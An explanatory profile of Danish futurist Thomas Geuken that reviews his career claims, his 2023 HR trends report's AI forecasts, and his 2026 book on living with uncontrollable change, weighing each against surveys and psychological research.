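# Thomas Geuken: his career as a futurist and his writing on work, leadership and AI

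## Who is Thomas Geuken, and what has he done in his career?

Thomas Geuken is a Danish psychologist, author and speaker who works as a futurist at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS; in Danish, Instituttet for Fremtidsforskning). He graduated in 1999 and trained executives for many years while also writing about leadership and working life. A report on the future of human resources (HR) followed in 2023. In 2026 he published *Tag fremtiden tilbage* (Take Back the Future), a book for general readers on how to live with large and frightening changes, including artificial intelligence.

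Nearly everything on public record about Geuken's career before 2023 comes from CIFS, which also sells his talks, so the details may be less reliable. Some of them also conflict.

### The institute and its trade

CIFS is an independent non-profit think tank. The economist Thorkil Kristensen, who was secretary-general of the OECD until that year, initiated it in 1969. Its staff advise companies and public bodies, run courses in thinking about the future, and publish reports and surveys. In one survey from 2025, only 24 per cent of Danes expected their descendants to have better lives than their own. Kentorp (2026) contrasted this figure with Geuken's cheerfulness in *Han har rådgivet topledere og regeringer* (He has advised top executives and governments), her interview with him for the business daily Børsen.

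The glossary in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using The Future* (2025) defines futures studies as the systematic, interdisciplinary exploration of "possible, probable, and preferred futures" and of the myths and worldviews beneath them. The word "futures" is deliberately plural, because what will probably happen if things go on as they are is only a small part of what could happen, and what people would like to happen is a separate matter. The glossary also borrows the futurist Sohail Inayatullah's image of alternative futures as a dance between structure (the weight of history) and agency (the capacity to influence what comes). Geuken's 2026 book is based on a very similar pairing.

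Strategic foresight is the use of futures studies to inform an organisation's decisions. Practitioners usually start from megatrends, which are broad, long-lasting changes such as ageing or automation, and treat these as given. They then write coherent accounts of different possible futures, called scenarios, and compare them to test a decision.

Suppose a town council wants to build a care home that will last forty years. Ageing is the megatrend, so the council can safely assume there will be more old people, but not that there will be enough nurses to look after them. It writes one scenario in which staff are plentiful and most residents move into the home, and another in which staff are scarce and people stay in their own houses with the help of machines. If the planned building makes sense only in the first scenario, the council might choose a smaller one, or one it can later convert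 into flats, without having to decide which scenario will come true.

Geuken holds to this distinction between scenarios and predictions. "We try to predict the future, but we can't," he told Kentorp, adding that people who try it over longer periods get tunnel vision. His position is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a futurist, because scenarios contain few statements that anyone can later mark right or wrong. Readers have to judge the work by other means, such as whether it helped somebody decide well.

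### Education, titles and dates

Geuken earned a master's degree in psychology from the University of Copenhagen in 1999, according to *Thomas Geuken*, his speaker-booking page at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. He is also a state-certified psychologist, which in Denmark requires a period of supervised practice after the degree. The page lists his fields as clinical psychology and the psychology of leadership and business.

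The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS) gives inconsistent dates for Geuken's career after 1999. On its speaker page, CIFS writes that he co-founded several start-ups in different industries, became an associate of the institute in 2005 and rose to Associate Director, but also that he has been part of the institute since 2008. Its staff profile, *Thomas Geuken*, gives neither year. According to the profile, he spent 15 years before his time at the institute as chief executive of a Copenhagen management consultancy that trained top executives in leadership.

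The gap between 2005 and 2008 is easy to explain, since he could have been a loose associate for three years before taking on a closer role. The 15 years are harder to explain. Counted from his degree in 1999, they run to 2014. To finish them by 2008 he would have had to start in 1993, six years before he graduated, and to finish by 2005 he would have had to start in 1990. A psychology student could run a consultancy, but is unlikely to have trained chief executives.

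The two roles most probably overlapped. If so, Geuken ran his firm and worked with CIFS on the side, and his "life at the institute" began only when CIFS became his main occupation, perhaps around 2014. This is an inference, not something CIFS states. The staff profile gives it some support, because CIFS describes his first book with the institute there as a cooperation, a word that suits an outside partner better than an employee.

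The figure may also be imprecise. In its short staff profile, CIFS uses "15 years" for how long he had given keynotes, how long he ran the consultancy and how long he had been writing articles. On its speaker page, it uses the same number for his years of research and talks, so the number is probably rounded. CIFS names neither the consultancy nor the start-ups, but the Danish business register would be the natural place to check, since it records who has run which company and when.

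CIFS also gives his title in two forms, "Associate Director" on the speaker page and "Associated Director" in the staff profile. The difference could be a slip in English, but an associate director normally ranks just below director, while an associated director would be attached to the institute from outside its permanent management. "Associated Director" is more consistent with the institute's other titles. Its staff list includes more than a dozen people titled "Associated Partner", while the directors who run departments appear as "Director, Head of" health, media or some other field. Geuken is the only Associated Director on the list, and CIFS assigns him no department.

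The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' staff list is undated, so it does not show whether Geuken still holds the title in late 2026. The last dated evidence that he works there is from 2 July 2026, when Kentorp called the institute his workplace. On 10 November, Thomson and Overgaard (2026) presented his new book to readers of the newspaper Jyllands-Posten in *Frygter du nogle gange, hvad fremtiden bringer?* (Do you sometimes fear what the future will bring?). He appears in the introduction only as "psychologist Thomas Geuken", but newspapers often shorten titles, so this is no sign that he had left.

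### Advisory work and talks

Geuken's work centres on leadership. His consultancy trained executives, and CIFS now markets him as an educator of top management. According to his CIFS staff profile, he has worked for companies including Google, Volvo, IKEA, Novo Nordisk, Nordea and Sony, as well as Deloitte and PwC, which sell management advice themselves. One of his standard keynotes is about teaching leaders "anticipatory mindsets", roughly the habit of considering several futures before committing to one. EGN, a peer network for business leaders, reports that he recently told executives that they lose sight of what they can influence if they spend all their energy on global crises.

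CIFS's speaker page lists one keynote by Geuken on the future of HR, the subject of his 2023 report, and another on how work, workforces and workplaces will change. It also lists a separate talk on robots and artificial intelligence.

His clients in education include the University of Copenhagen, Roskilde University and several business academies. In culture, they include the film company Nordisk Film, the broadcasters TV 2 and DR, and several arts councils. He also has a business background in culture. He used to own a music studio and production company, and has more recently invested in a game studio. He also hosts talk shows on stage with rock musicians, including Jesper Binzer, the singer of the Danish band D-A-D.

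There is less evidence of Geuken's work in mental health than in his other fields. He has clinical training, and CIFS offers a keynote on the subject. The client list includes Rigshospitalet, a large Copenhagen hospital, and regional health services, but CIFS does not connect them with mental health, and a hospital may just as well hire a psychologist to train its managers.

The whole list has the same uncertainty, because CIFS, which compiled it, gives no dates, assignments or results for any of the names. "Google" could mean a year of advice or one afternoon's talk. CIFS also counts more than 60 municipalities, which would be well over half of Denmark's 98 if all are Danish. It describes him as a "special strategic advisor" to governments but doesn't name any. Kentorp's headline in Børsen also describes him as advising governments.

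CIFS chose testimonials from three clients for the speaker page. Erik Kayser of Implement Consulting Group, a Danish consultancy, gives the most detail. He hired Geuken twice, for a business conference and for the start of a project, and reports that participants felt able to challenge their organisations to be more innovative. Tine Weppler, a director at the publisher Gyldendal, took "note after note" and has since quoted him in her teaching and in business development. Martin Trolle of the technology distributor Tech Data recommends him as a motivational speaker. All three praise his energy, but none describes a decision that turned out better because of his advice. The testimonials are decent evidence that he engages an audience, and Weppler's remark suggests that some of the content stays with people afterwards.

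CIFS singles out two talks that Geuken gave abroad. One, to a chamber of commerce in New York, was titled "Disruptive Management - How to liberate Management from its current prison". In the other, according to his staff profile, he spoke about creativity and turning ideas into action at "M.I.T.'s TEDx Europe conference". TEDx events are local conferences run by independent organisers under licence from the American talk series TED, and they are usually named after the city or university that hosts them. "TEDx Europe" does not follow that pattern, and CIFS does not give a year or city or explain the role of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The event may well have had a slightly different name, but it remains unidentified, and the mention of MIT does not establish a link between Geuken and the university.

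### Books and articles before 2023

Geuken wrote at least two books before the HR report. CIFS describes *All Dressed Up - But Nowhere to Go* as his first in cooperation with the institute, and credits it with giving a voice to "an entire generation of start-ups". According to CIFS, the book mainly argues that leaders with real passion can revive a business by turning idealism, culture and social awareness into commercial success, and it proposes an alternative way of organising a company to do this. The other book is *Rock 'n' roll leadership*, whose subtitle refers to bringing "nerve and edginess" back into organisations. CIFS does not say which book came first.

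CIFS gives no year, publisher or co-author for either book. It calls the first a Scandinavian landmark and Geuken a critically acclaimed author, but cites no critics or sales figures, so these descriptions are best read as advertising. The claim that idealism can pay is difficult to establish, because idealistic companies that failed seldom end up in books about leadership. A reader would want to know how many of those failed companies Geuken looked at.

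In both books and the New York talk, Geuken blames organisations' troubles on stale management and says their leaders need more conviction and nerve. None of the three deals with technology, at least as CIFS describes them. Geuken held this psychologist's view of business before he published anything about machines.

His articles are the hardest part of his output to assess. CIFS credits him with more than 30 over fifteen years on its staff profile, covering leadership, psychology and the overlap between art, culture and business, and with "over four dozen" on its speaker page. Both counts can be true, and CIFS may have updated only one page. Neither page lists any titles.

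## How did his work on HR and leadership lead him to write about AI?

Geuken seems to have come to AI through his work on HR. His earlier books were about stale management, and his earliest known text that deals with AI is Geuken and Mehlsen's *Unlocking the Future of People & Organisations* (2023), a catalogue of 38 trends for executives and HR departments. It presents AI as one of many changes coming to the office. No published explanation of the move is known, so this account is inferred from the order of his publications. He may have written about AI earlier, but this is less likely because the subjects that the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies lists for his older articles do not include technology.

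### The 2016 project on the future of work

Geuken introduces the report as a successor to an international project that CIFS ran in 2016 on the future of "work, workforce, and workplace". The project was meant to guide companies' decisions over ten years. Then the pandemic arrived, and by 2022 the remote and hybrid work that CIFS had placed in the future was ordinary for many office workers.

The closest published match is a December 2017 book, *The ISS 2020 Vision: Future of Work, Workforce and Workplace*, which CIFS produced with the facilities services company ISS. According to a trade-press notice from FMLink, *Get insights into the ways FMs can help workplaces* (2017), the research included a survey of 1,495 facilities managers and service professionals and more than 50 interviews. The book was the last of six in a seven-year collaboration. Notes to an episode of the podcast Workplace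 Matters describe the book's four scenarios, which differ mainly in how far automation goes and how much priority sustainability gets. The match is imperfect because a series looking towards 2020 does not have a ten-year horizon from 2016. The book may be only one product of the project.

It is unclear whether Geuken took part. He was already associated with CIFS by then, and he now offers a keynote on the same three words, "Work, Workforce, and Workplace". But another director, Jeffrey Saunders, was the institute's spokesman for the book, and neither FMLink nor the podcast notes mention Geuken.

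The 2023 report does have much in common with Saunders's earlier writing. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Social Innovation in the Work Place* (2019), a discussion paper for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, Saunders described companies that replace permanent staff with project workers and hierarchies with loose networks. Both ideas appear as trends in the 2023 report. Citing a 2016 study by CIFS and ISS, Saunders also noted that employers were developing AI tools to assess job applications, and he asked how far people would let organisations go in monitoring them. The institute had therefore been working on AI in offices for about seven years before Geuken's report, whatever his own part in that work.

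### Who wrote the 2023 report, and how

CIFS calls Geuken "the author" on the download page for *Unlocking the Future of People and Organisations* and on its speaker page. But the report itself credits both him and Kristian Mehlsen, a futurist and the institute's chief operating officer, with developing the trends. Geuken alone signed the introduction, so he was probably the lead author, but there is no way to tell which of them wrote a given trend.

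The credits also include a notice that the trends "do not necessarily reflect opinions by CIFS", although the institute's name is on the cover and Geuken shares the trends "on behalf of" the institute in the introduction.

Geuken and Mehlsen first interviewed chief executives and HR departments at unnamed international companies and identified more than 80 problems in HR. Most of these concerned knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. They then compared the problems with the institute's megatrends and arrived at 38 trends, listing the one to four megatrends behind each. They sorted the trends into five clusters and three time horizons: trends to act on within one to two years, to plan for over two to four, and to envision over four to six. Each company is supposed to rearrange the trends to suit itself, because an IT firm may already be experiencing one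 that is years away for a more conservative industry.

This is a sensible way to run a workshop, but as research it leaves a lot out. Geuken and Mehlsen do not say how many interviews they held, which industries or countries the companies came from, what questions they asked, or how they reduced 80 problems to 38 trends. They also do not estimate how likely any trend is. The choice of interviewees matters too, because executives and HR managers can report their own worries. The credits do not mention interviews with ordinary employees, although several of the trends concern how closely employers should watch them.

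There are no alternative scenarios in the report either. Geuken introduces the trends with a line from John Naisbitt, the American author who popularised the word megatrend: "Trends, like horses, are easier to ride in the direction they are going." That is good advice if the horse keeps going the same way. For the case where it doesn't, a reader would have to write the scenarios separately. (CIFS offers to help with this, for a fee, on the last page.)

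### How much of it is about AI

Six of the 38 trends have "AI & Automation" among their megatrends.

| Cluster | Trends | With "AI & Automation" |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership & Organisation | 4 | 0 |
| Life & Career | 8 | 0 |
| People & Talent | 10 | 1 |
| Work & Technology | 6 | 3 |
| Culture & Workspace | 10 | 2 |

By comparison, 29 trends have "Individualisation & Empowerment". The report is mostly about what employees want from work. Of the six trends, only "Smart tech & analytics" and "Your robot colleague" discuss AI or automation directly. The other four are about hybrid working, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets), health benefits such as paying for employees to freeze their eggs, and "digital dexterity", which is about getting staff to use new IT systems at all.

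"Smart tech & analytics" is the more careful of these two. Geuken and Mehlsen expect companies to collect data from a growing number of connected devices and analyse it automatically to improve employees' performance and how the business runs. But they warn that anyone who searches a very large data set for patterns will find some that have nothing to do with reality.

The warning is correct. Suppose a company compares 200 measurements of its staff, from arrival times to email length, with who resigned last year, and none of them has any connection with resigning. A standard statistical test accepts a false pattern one time in twenty, so the company should expect to find about ten false "warning signs" of resignation. If it acts on them, it could treat people as disloyal because they write short emails. Geuken and Mehlsen recommend caution and careful interpretation, but they do not mention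 the practical remedy, which is to check each pattern again on new data.

Geuken and Mehlsen are much bolder in "The quantified employee", which does not have the AI tag but covers closely related ground. It describes employers using sensors, tracking devices and biometric measurements to find inefficiencies and improve safety and well-being. They also raise brain scans at job interviews and genetic data as a way to understand personality, but concede that the science is "still largely immature". Finally, they point to the millions of smartwatches already sold and conclude that HR "will need to get access to private health data" to tailor working conditions to each person.

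That conclusion does not follow, because people buying watches to count their own steps is not evidence that their employers need the figures. European data protection law gives health data special protection, and consent is a weak basis for collecting it at work, because few employees feel free to refuse the person who decides their pay. Geuken and Mehlsen note elsewhere in the report that help with employees' health can seem invasive, but they leave that concern out of their discussion of the trend where it matters most.

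Lexica, an AI image generator, also produced all the report's illustrations from the team's prompts, and Geuken and Mehlsen call it "our robot co-worker". Using a machine for illustration, which is creative work, fits poorly with another of their trends, "Competitive creativity", in which automation takes over routine work and leaves people a growing share of creative jobs. Geuken and Mehlsen even mention chatbots that compose music and write fiction, but they don't discuss how these affect the idea that creative work is safe from automation.

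### "Your robot colleague"

Most of what the report says about AI is in this trend. Its megatrends are AI and automation, greater interconnectedness, and globalisation, from which Geuken and Mehlsen conclude that people will need different skills. They expect employees and machines to work side by side and improve each other's work, in what they call a "co-botic revolution". They ask, without answering, whether tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, could raise the productivity of office work as much as new factories raised that of manual work in the early 1900s.

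They also leave the reader to work out what to decide in response to a trend. For example, the HR department of an insurance company with 200 claims handlers might receive an offer of software that drafts annual performance reviews. From the megatrend, the company can start by assuming that such software will become cheaper and more common. From the trend, it can see that it needs to work out how managers and software should share the job of judging people. Because the product is already on sale, the company puts the matter in the one-to-two-year group and has to act now.

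The company could buy the software for everyone or refuse it. A more cautious choice would be a one-year trial in which each manager writes a review before seeing the software's draft, and HR looks into the cases where the two differ widely. The trial would not affect pay or promotion. The company would then learn whether the software detects things that managers miss or merely favors whoever answers the most emails, and it would lose little if the software disappointed. The trend is helpful when used this way, even if the forecasts that come with it are wrong.

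### The two forecasts

In "Your robot colleague", Geuken and Mehlsen forecast that roughly 25 per cent of current jobs, in production, services and knowledge work, will be automated within ten years. They also forecast that by 2030 employers will rely on algorithms to manage white-collar staff and assess their effectiveness.

The two forecasts are odd here, given Geuken's remarks to Kentorp about prediction. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Foresight* page describes foresight as "not about predicting the future". Both forecasts also reach beyond 2029, the end of the report's longest horizon. Geuken and Mehlsen give no source for either, though for digital dexterity they cite a 2018 study by the research firm Gartner and quote several of its figures.

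The United States has roughly 160 million people in work, so 25 per cent of its jobs would be about 40 million by 2033. Wittrock (2025), in an article for the University of Southern Denmark on whether robots take jobs, cites a 2020 MIT report which found that industrial robots had replaced about 400,000 American manufacturing jobs, a hundredth of what the forecast would require. The comparison is not quite fair to Geuken and Mehlsen, because AI could spread far faster than robots did. Somebody has to build and install a robot arm, while a company can give new software to all its staff in a day. But Geuken and Mehlsen offer no argument for why the change would be a hundred times larger, and their forecast needs one.

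It is also unclear what would count as automating a job. The figure of 25 per cent looks high if a job is automated only when nobody holds it any more, but it could easily be too low if software doing most of the tasks under a person's supervision is enough. Lexica made the pictures for the report, but the credits still list a human art director, Sara Frostig, so Lexica may have automated a job or only some of the tasks that an illustrator would otherwise have done.

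Total employment would not show whether the forecast had come true, since new jobs can replace the old ones. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, on its page about work, calls it "an open question" whether automation will destroy more jobs than it creates. That is compatible with the forecast, but the tone is very different. In *AI, Job Disruption, and Preparing for What's Next*, an interview for SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, Geuken's colleague Bugge Hansen likewise treats job disruption as one of the critical uncertainties for organisations. The 25 per cent figure is too vague and too poorly supported to plan staffing around, and is best read as a way of telling HR managers that the change will be big.

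The forecast about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess people's work, contains several claims, some much stronger than others. The mildest is that employers will use algorithms to help assess office staff. Saunders's evidence on job applications suggests that employers were moving this way by 2016, and it would be surprising if they had stopped by 2030. Geuken and Mehlsen also predict that software will generate performance reviews automatically, that "attitude and emotional profiles" will decide who is fit for a job or a promotion, and that other companies on the same platform will be able to see those profiles.

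These last claims are doubtful, at least in Europe. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could still build a profile from questionnaires or written messages, but data protection law would restrict sharing it with other companies. A practical problem is that software that learns from a company's past decisions, such as appraisals, tends to repeat them, including any bias in them. Saunders's reading list includes a 2018 Reuters story about an AI recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it had shown bias against women.

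In 2030, this forecast will probably look right if researchers ask employers whether they use any software to schedule or monitor staff, but it will probably look wrong if they ask whether software decides promotions without a manager. Geuken and Mehlsen wrote the passage in the present tense ("By 2030, employers rely on algorithms"), which is how futurists usually write scenarios. It may have started as one, but with no other scenario beside it, it reads as a prediction.

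### The keynote on robots and AI

One of the seven keynotes that CIFS advertises for Geuken is "Navigating the Realm of Robots & Artificial Intelligence with Confidence". CIFS gives no date or summary, so the keynote could be older or newer than the report. Its title mentions confidence but not technical knowledge, which suggests a focus on the audience's state of mind.

In "Digital dexterity", Geuken and Mehlsen tell leaders to address employees' "deeply held, subconscious apprehensions" about new technology as well as the IT systems themselves. In their trend on well-being, they describe "techno-stress", the inability to cope with modern technology, as a blind spot for organisations that think they are preparing for the future. In both, they focus on how people feel about technology and write little about how it works, which would suit a psychologist. Others at the institute cover the technical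 side, including Hansen, who heads its work on technology.

Geuken and Mehlsen warn that if HR departments are too slow to innovate, the algorithms that already run buildings and supply chains will take over their work. This is the most direct link they make between Geuken's work on HR and his writing on AI, and it gives his usual audience a personal stake in AI. But the description of *What value can HR create in the future?*, an undated Ennova video in which he discusses the questions HR should be asking, does not mention AI.

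In 2023, Geuken treated AI as a new colleague that HR departments could plan for. By 2026, according to EGN, he was listing it with climate change and geopolitics among the forces that no leader can control.

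## What does his 2026 book say about living with AI and other large changes?

EGN took that list from *Tag fremtiden tilbage* (Take Back the Future), in which Geuken combines futures studies with psychology to help people act again when they feel overwhelmed by the future. EGN gives no publisher or publication date, but the book probably came out around midsummer 2026. EGN's article, which announces a webinar with Geuken on 14 August, calls the book new, and on 2 July Kentorp introduced her interview with him by writing that Danes have lost faith in the future but can "take it back".

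EGN writes for business leaders and was promoting its own webinar, which may be why the book sounds like a management book in its article. The article also mixes Geuken's quoted words with EGN's summary of them. (A passage on leaders' well-being quotes someone called Lill, and is not part of Geuken's argument.)

### Two kinds of future

Geuken distinguishes between the Future with a capital F, which consists of global forces that "we cannot control," as he told EGN, and the future with a lowercase f, which people can influence through their decisions, relationships and priorities. EGN's summary places artificial intelligence under the capital F, along with geopolitics, climate change and technological development. EGN does not quote him directly on this list, but it is probably his, because the review in Jyllands-Posten opens with nearly the same threats.

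The Stoic philosopher Epictetus began his handbook with this distinction, and the American management writer Stephen Covey taught it to executives in 1989 as the "circle of concern" and the smaller "circle of influence". Geuken also explains how people lose sight of the smaller circle and proposes imagination as a remedy.

He calls the present the Age of Unrest, in which conflicts, crises and new technology take up most of people's attention. When the large Future "takes up too much space", he argues, people forget how much control they have over the small one. He writes, "You go from being the navigator to becoming a passenger." The last stage is learned futurelessness, in which "you give up before you've even tried". For example, a head teacher might drop a planned course on AI because the material would be out of date in a year.

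Geuken thinks the single optimistic vision that many leaders would offer rarely works, because "fear is merely suppressed and sooner or later, it returns". It also leaves the organisation without an alternative if the vision is wrong.

He recommends "realistic optimism" instead. A leader should face the hard facts about the large Future while imagining hopeful directions for the small one. EGN lists some errors that he thinks get in the way: leaders overrate their own strategies, groups silence their critics, and people under great uncertainty choose what is familiar over what is necessary. He wants the optimism to be realistic because these errors can mislead a hopeful leader.

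### How a manager might use it

Suppose a woman runs an accountancy firm in Aarhus with thirty employees, twenty of whom keep the books for small companies. Software can do more of that work every few months. She can't control how fast it improves, what it costs or what the tax authorities will accept from it, so these belong to the Future with a capital F. Her lowercase future includes the things she can decide, such as which tasks to hand to the software, how many trainees to hire, how long a contract to sign with the supplier, and what to tell her staff.

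If learned futurelessness has set in, she waits. If she prefers a single optimistic vision, she announces that AI will free everyone for interesting advisory work, stops hiring trainees and signs a five-year contract. Imagining several scenarios would show her how much she is risking on that vision. In one, small companies buy the software themselves and leave, so she has hardly anyone left to advise. In another, they stay because they want a person to be responsible for the figures, but they pay for only a third of the hours. In a third, the software makes so many expensive mistakes that experienced bookkeepers are in demand, and she has not trained any.

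She might sign for one year, hire two trainees where she used to hire four, and teach them to check the software's work. She could also ask her ten largest clients what they would still pay a person to do, which would give her some idea of which scenario she is in. Each of these modest steps makes sense in at least two of the scenarios. She could also explain the plan to her staff, including what she doesn't know.

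However, three scenarios are seldom equally likely, even though they look that way on a whiteboard. If there is only a one in twenty chance that bookkeepers will be in demand, she should not hire trainees for that reason. To weigh the scenarios, she has to predict how good the software will be in two years. Geuken's advice to imagine several futures can help her look beyond her favourite one, but it doesn't help her decide how much to commit to each.

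### Is AI beyond a leader's control?

The accountant cannot slow AI down, but the companies that choose which systems to build and sell can, and so can the legislators who choose what to allow. AI's course depends on decisions that people make every week, although EGN's list makes it sound beyond human control. Geopolitics and, to a large extent, climate change also depend on people's decisions.

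The best defence of Geuken is that control depends on who is acting. He defines the lowercase future by what people can influence, so the boundary between the two futures should move with the person. The accountant cannot control AI law, but a member of the European Parliament can vote on it. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies names Google and several governments among Geuken's clients, so some of the people he has advised may have influence over things that EGN describes as beyond control. On this reading, the list is shorthand for what an ordinary manager cannot control, and the distinction between the two futures holds.

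Asking first what you personally control works less well for groups. No single accountant can change a law on AI, but a professional association can lobby for a change, and a trade union can bargain over how employers monitor their staff. If every member starts by asking what she personally controls, she will find that it is almost nothing, and the association will never get started. Advice that calms one anxious person could then leave the large decisions to whoever is already making them. Geuken includes relationships among the ways to influence the future, which leaves room for joint action, but in EGN's article he applies the idea only inside organisations.

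His colleagues at the institute have written about the collective side in *Fremtidsbarometer 2025*, a survey of how Danes see the future (Petersen, Hanghøj and colleagues, 2025). They describe the sense that people can shape the future as a motivating force "both individually and collectively", and warn that pessimism can turn into apathy and make the political system less effective. They also asked about a collective remedy, a national commissioner for future generations like the one in Wales, which 55 per cent of Danes would support and 10 per cent would oppose.

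Geuken has made no known public statements about AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), AI law or catastrophic risks from AI, so his views on them are unknown.

### Does imagining the future help people act?

Geuken told EGN that "your capacity to imagine defines your capacity to act." Psychologists have tested parts of this claim.

His term "learned futurelessness" is almost certainly a play on "learned helplessness", which comes from experiments by the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. In 1967 they gave electric shocks to dogs. One group could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while another received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later all the dogs could escape new shocks by jumping over a low barrier, but six of the eight that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks hardly ever did.

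Maier and Seligman revised the theory in 2016, after decades of research on the brain. They concluded that passivity is the default response to long-lasting distress, and that what an animal learns is that it has control. Findings about dogs in a laboratory may not apply to a manager reading about AI, but the revision partly supports Geuken, because it suggests that people can learn not to give up. But the dogs in the first group learned by actually stopping the shocks, so the accountant might gain more from making one small change that works than from spending an afternoon imagining.

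Imagination may even do harm. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002), Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer asked 83 graduates looking for work how likely they thought they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had pleasant daydreams about it. Two years later, those who had rated their chances highly had done better than the rest. Those who had daydreamed more had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. The study cannot prove the daydreams were to blame, since people who dislike applying for jobs may also daydream more. But Oettingen and Mayer found the same pattern among students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip surgery.

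Oettingen's remedy looks a lot like realistic optimism. People imagine a wish coming true, then the main obstacle in themselves, and then decide what they will do when they meet it. In a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 15,907 participants, Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai (2021) found that the technique had an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations on reaching goals. A typical person who used it did better than about 63 per cent of those who did not. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

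These studies are fairly good evidence for combining hope with hard facts and for Geuken's warning against purely cheerful visions, but weaker evidence for the rest of his advice. The participants had personal goals, such as studying or exercising more, and each imagined one desired outcome. The studies do not show whether imagining several futures helps a company, or helps anyone deal with a change as large as AI.

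Maessen's dissertation on how organisations imagine alternative futures, *Probing Futures, Acting Today*, is closer to Geuken's subject. Like Geuken, she finds that organisations often consider only conventional futures because they extrapolate in a straight line from the present. But she treats aligning what people do today with an unconventional future as a separate difficulty. This fits the case of the accountant, who could think of three scenarios in an hour but would then need months to retrain her staff.

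### How gloomy are the Danes?

The book has had little press coverage, and the only known Danish review appeared in Jyllands-Posten on 10 November. The reviewer, Jonas Sejr Thomson, opens by describing himself sprawled on his kitchen floor, sighing because he has no future. When he tries to picture one, he sees only a grey fog of artificial intelligence, war and climate crisis. Overgaard illustrated the review, which is friendly to the book. According to its headline, anyone who fears the future should "seriously consider" reading the book.

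Thomson writes that the future is hard to make out because it became much more uncertain and frightening in 2017. He may have taken the year from Geuken, but it is a surprising choice, since the pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT all came later.

The newspaper also published the review, again with drawings by Overgaard, under the title *Du skal ikke frygte fremtiden! Du skal forestille dig den!* (2026) (Don't fear the future! Imagine it!). The first half of the title contradicts Geuken's advice. He wants people to face what frightens them, and he thinks fear comes back if they push it away.

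Many Danes share Thomson's mood, but not a majority. Petersen and colleagues used an online survey of 1,003 Danes, which the polling company Epinion conducted in July and August 2025. Asked about the next 10 to 20 years, 52 per cent were mainly hopeful and 43 per cent mainly worried, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The figure that Kentorp quoted, the 24 per cent who expect their descendants to have better lives, comes from a separate question, on which 32 per cent expected worse lives and 36 per cent expected neither better nor worse.

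People also seem to fear other things more than AI. Petersen and colleagues asked people to describe, in three words, the 2040 they feared. War came up most often, and personal fears included loneliness, illness, poverty and death. AI is not among the words in the published chart, although the researchers mention it as a new source of worry. Some people may have had it in mind when they wrote "unemployed".

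Petersen and colleagues point to another finding that is awkward for Geuken. For about twenty years, the EU's Eurobarometer surveys asked Europeans what they expected for the economy and for their own jobs. Expectations for the economy rose and fell with each crisis, but expectations for their own jobs hardly changed. Even in bad years, around 60 per cent expected no change and 20 per cent expected an improvement. Most people already seem to separate their own future from the wider future, and bad news about the wider future does not automatically lower their expectations for themselves. Geuken could answer that people may expect to keep their jobs and still feel like passengers.

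The Danish survey cannot settle that because it reports no question on whether people feel able to influence the future. It does show that hope rises with income. Two thirds of people in the richest households were mainly hopeful, and they may well have more control over their lives and less to fear. The difference between income groups is hard to explain by imagination.

The closest evidence on influence comes from an interview printed with the survey, in which Jukka Vahti of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra reports that Finns generally feel able to influence the future, but only 15 per cent feel able to influence the future of their own municipality. Because a municipality is small and close, Geuken would presumably count much of what happens there as the future with a lowercase f. Vahti sees the figure as a problem of democracy and wants people to have more ways to take part than voting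 every four years. His colleague Sanna Rekola adds that Finnish politicians are more optimistic than the public because they have more power to act, and that they see AI as an opportunity while other citizens are more sceptical.
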